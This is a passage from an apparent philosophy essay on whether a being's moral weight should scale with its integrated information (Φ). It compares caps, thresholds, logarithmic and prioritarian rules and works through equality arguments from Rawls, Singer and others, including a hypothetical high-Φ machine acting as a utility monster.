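A cap, C, limits the machine's weight without raising the insect's, but someone has to choose its level. If C is 65,536, all three beings count equally, while if C is a thousand times the human-like being's Φ, the machine counts for as much as a thousand such beings.

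IIT doesn't supply a level for the cap, C, because the maximum Φ depends on the number of units in a system, and a system can always have more units. Setting C at a typical human's Φ would give humans the highest possible weight, but only because people chose that level, and it would require knowing a typical human's Φ. A smoother rule, f(Φ) = Φ/(Φ + K), lets the weight approach 1 gradually, but K, the Φ at which a being gets half the maximum weight, is just as hard to justify as C.

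With a threshold, a small physical change can decide whether a being counts at all. The human-like being in the table has a Φ 18 million times T, but if it loses one of its six units, its Φ falls to about 4.3 billion, well below T, and its pain no longer counts.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) considers the usual defence of a threshold for moral status, that it is vague rather than arbitrary. People accept this about the voting age. Three is clearly too young and thirty is clearly too old, so a society picks an age in the disputed range. But the disputed range also has edges, and a tiny difference still decides whether a being falls inside it. Vagueness is also harder to accept when it means that one of two almost identical beings matters and the other doesn't.

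The paper also rejects a comparison with freezing water. Physics explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, but nothing similar explains why moral status should begin at a particular level of autonomy. IIT's supporters can answer this better than most if they set the threshold at zero, the only threshold the theory supports, but a bacterium with a tiny amount of experience would then have the same weight as a person.

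The paper itself proposes that crossing a threshold should change status only moderately, and that large differences in status should depend on how far beings are from the threshold. Applying this to Φ would remove the sudden drop, but it would also give people with different values of Φ different weights.

### Rewards for splitting a system

The logarithmic rules are concave, so each extra unit of Φ adds less weight than the one before. A concave rule gives a fixed amount of Φ more total weight when it is divided among several minds than when it is all in one. But splitting a system may also destroy Φ, so the effect of splitting on total weight depends on how the system is wired.

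The next table compares two splits. In the first, a ten-unit complex with a Φ of 2^(2^10) becomes two five-unit complexes, each with a Φ of 2^(2^5). In the second, a copying ring of 100 units, all off, becomes ten closed rings of ten.

| Rule | One complex of ten | Two of five, together | One ring of 100 | Ten rings of ten, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2^1024 | 2^33 | 143 | 143 |
| Logarithmic | 1,024 | 64 | 7.2 | 39 |
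| Twice logarithmic | 10.0 | 10.1 | 3.0 | 23 |

For a system near the ceiling, keeping it whole still gives a much larger total weight under one logarithm, but splitting it makes almost no difference under two. Splitting the ring multiplies the total weight by more than five under one logarithm and by nearly eight under two. A planner using either rule should therefore split the ring if all these systems were equally content, but join the small rings together if they were suffering.

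A cap creates a similar incentive. If C equals the human-like being's Φ, an engineer with 600 units could build one enormous mind with a weight of 1 or a hundred human-like minds with a combined weight of 100. The cap therefore replaces the single utility monster with many minds, each just large enough to get the maximum weight.

### Equality among people

Arneson (1999) says almost everyone affirms the platitude that all humans have equal moral status and that their comparable interests should count the same in social policy. A weight that rises with Φ conflicts with this because differences between people's brains would give them different weights.

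Suppose one person's complex has 1,000,000 units, another's has 1,000,010, and both have close to the maximum Phi for their size. If weight is the logarithm of Phi, the second person counts for 1,024 times as much as the first. If the logarithm is taken twice, the second person counts for only 0.001 per cent more. Under a cap or threshold that both exceed, they count equally.

Even a difference of 0.001 per cent can decide who is saved. If a lifeguard can save only one of these two people, and both have the same amount to lose, the twice-logarithmic rule always requires saving the one with the larger complex, whereas someone who believes in equal status would toss a coin.

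Φ may also change from hour to hour as people get sleepy. Under the linear rule, a hospital with one dose of painkiller might have to give it to the more alert of two patients, even if the other was in much worse pain.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) uses the idea of a range property to explain how people can be equal even though their abilities differ. Being inside a circle is a range property, because all the points inside are equally inside, even though some are closer to the centre. Rawls thinks that everyone with a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good has a claim to equal justice, and that a greater capacity brings no greater claim. An undeveloped capacity is enough, so infants qualify.

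Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, compares this to residence. Someone who lives near a country's border is as much a resident as someone who lives in the middle.

A defender of Φ could use the idea of a range property to support a cap or threshold that every conscious human exceeds. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, reports wide agreement that range properties are among the most promising ways to reconcile equality with human differences. But if more Φ makes an insect's pain matter more, it is hard to see why more Φ should stop mattering once a being reaches the human range.

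Carter (*Basic Equality Revisited*, 2021) replies that we can have moral reasons to focus on the range property without denying the underlying differences. He thinks society does, and should, construct a person's status on the basis of the range property alone. This works well for a status such as citizenship, but it is much less help to someone who believes that additional consciousness in itself makes a harm worse, because that belief is about the differences Carter wants to set aside.

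Rawls argues that differences in ability threaten equality when a moral theory requires people to maximise something, because the differences then affect how much of it they can produce. His own theory doesn't require maximising anything, so he doesn't need to look for such differences. A Φ-weighted sum is the kind of quantity he has in mind, and adding a range property to it doesn't supply his reason for ignoring differences within the range. Rawls also says that his theory of justice gives no account of how people should treat animals, so it can't determine how a chicken's welfare compares with a person's.

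IIT's all-or-nothing distinction between complexes and other sets of units doesn't settle whether a complex's Φ should affect its weight, though it might seem to give the theory a range property of its own. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane draws a similar distinction for interests, arguing that a being either has them or doesn't, so all beings with interests have equal moral worth. Zuolo objects that having money is also all-or-nothing in this sense, yet some people have much more money than others. The same objection applies to complexes, since they can differ in Φ.

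### Equal interests, whatever the Φ

Another form of equality applies to interests, whatever the status of those who have them. In *All Animals are Equal*, Peter Singer argues that the basic principle is equal consideration, which may lead to different treatment. Giving a pig a vote would be pointless, but its pain should count as much as a similar pain in a person. In a passage Zuolo quotes, Singer compares the principle to a pair of scales that weigh interests regardless of whose they are.

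In a welfare sum, this means setting f(Φ) = 1 for every being, so that Φ could affect the sum only through the welfare figures. Two equally bad toothaches would count equally whether they occurred at noon or at midnight, in a person or in a machine.

Zuolo thinks the principle of equal consideration of interests is only weakly egalitarian, because without an "interestometer" to measure interests we can rarely know that two of them are equal, and if we did know, it would be obvious that they should get equal weight. But the principle still rules out a Φ multiplier, which gives unequal weight even to pains stipulated to be equally bad.

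Valadez, in *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, objects that we can't compare interests without considering the animals that have them. A gorilla must eat for hours every day, but a ball python can go months without food, so missing a day's food is far worse for the gorilla. He concludes that animals need different levels of moral status. The example doesn't require different levels, because the gorilla loses more welfare by going hungry.

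A defender of Φ could instead argue that two pains of the same intensity can differ. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists as an open question whether such pains could differ in degree of consciousness in a way that affects how bad they are. If the more conscious pain were worse for the being that felt it, Singer's principle would already give that pain more weight.

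Equal consideration also has a drawback, because it allows vast numbers of insects, or one machine with enormously intense pleasures, to dominate total welfare.

### Changing the sum

Besides the weight, the calculation includes each being's welfare u, which prioritarians replace with g(u), where g is a function that rises more and more slowly. They do this because they think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They don't need to value equality for its own sake. Arneson (2014) explains that valuing equality in this way faces the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, making well-off people worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody.

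Whether giving priority to the worse off restrains a utility monster depends on where the Φ multiplier is applied. Priority seems a natural remedy because a being that already has an excellent life has less claim to further benefits.

Suppose a machine has a Φ of 10^15, and its welfare could rise from 0 to 0.0001 if the welfare of eight billion people, each with a Φ of 1, fell from 5 to 4. For simplicity, let g(u) = √u.

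| Rule | Machine's gain | People's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No priority: Φ × u | 100 billion | 8 billion |
| Priority, then Φ: Φ × √u | 10 trillion | 1.9 billion |
| Φ, then priority: √(Φ × u) | 316,000 | 1.9 billion |

Applying priority before Φ makes the problem much worse. The machine's welfare is barely above zero, so it counts as worse off than everyone else and its claim becomes stronger. Applying Φ first makes the machine count as extremely well off, so the people outweigh it. But √(Φ × u) equals √Φ × √u, so welfare is still weighted by the square root of Φ, and a machine with a Φ of 10^24 would again outweigh the people.

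If the machine is slightly uncomfortable, applying Φ first also gives its discomfort priority over every human agony. A welfare of −0.0001 becomes −100 billion, which makes the machine by far the worst-off being in existence. (The square root doesn't work for negative numbers, so g would need a different form.)

A simpler remedy is to limit how much any one being can contribute. If each being's weighted welfare must stay between −10 and +10, the machine can never gain more than 20 points, so it can't outweigh a loss of one point each for eight billion people. But the machine reaches the lower limit at a welfare of −10^-14, so the total is the same whether it is very slightly uneasy or in agony. The limit also applies to each being separately, so an owner who wanted more influence could divide the machine into a thousand smaller ones, each with its own limit.
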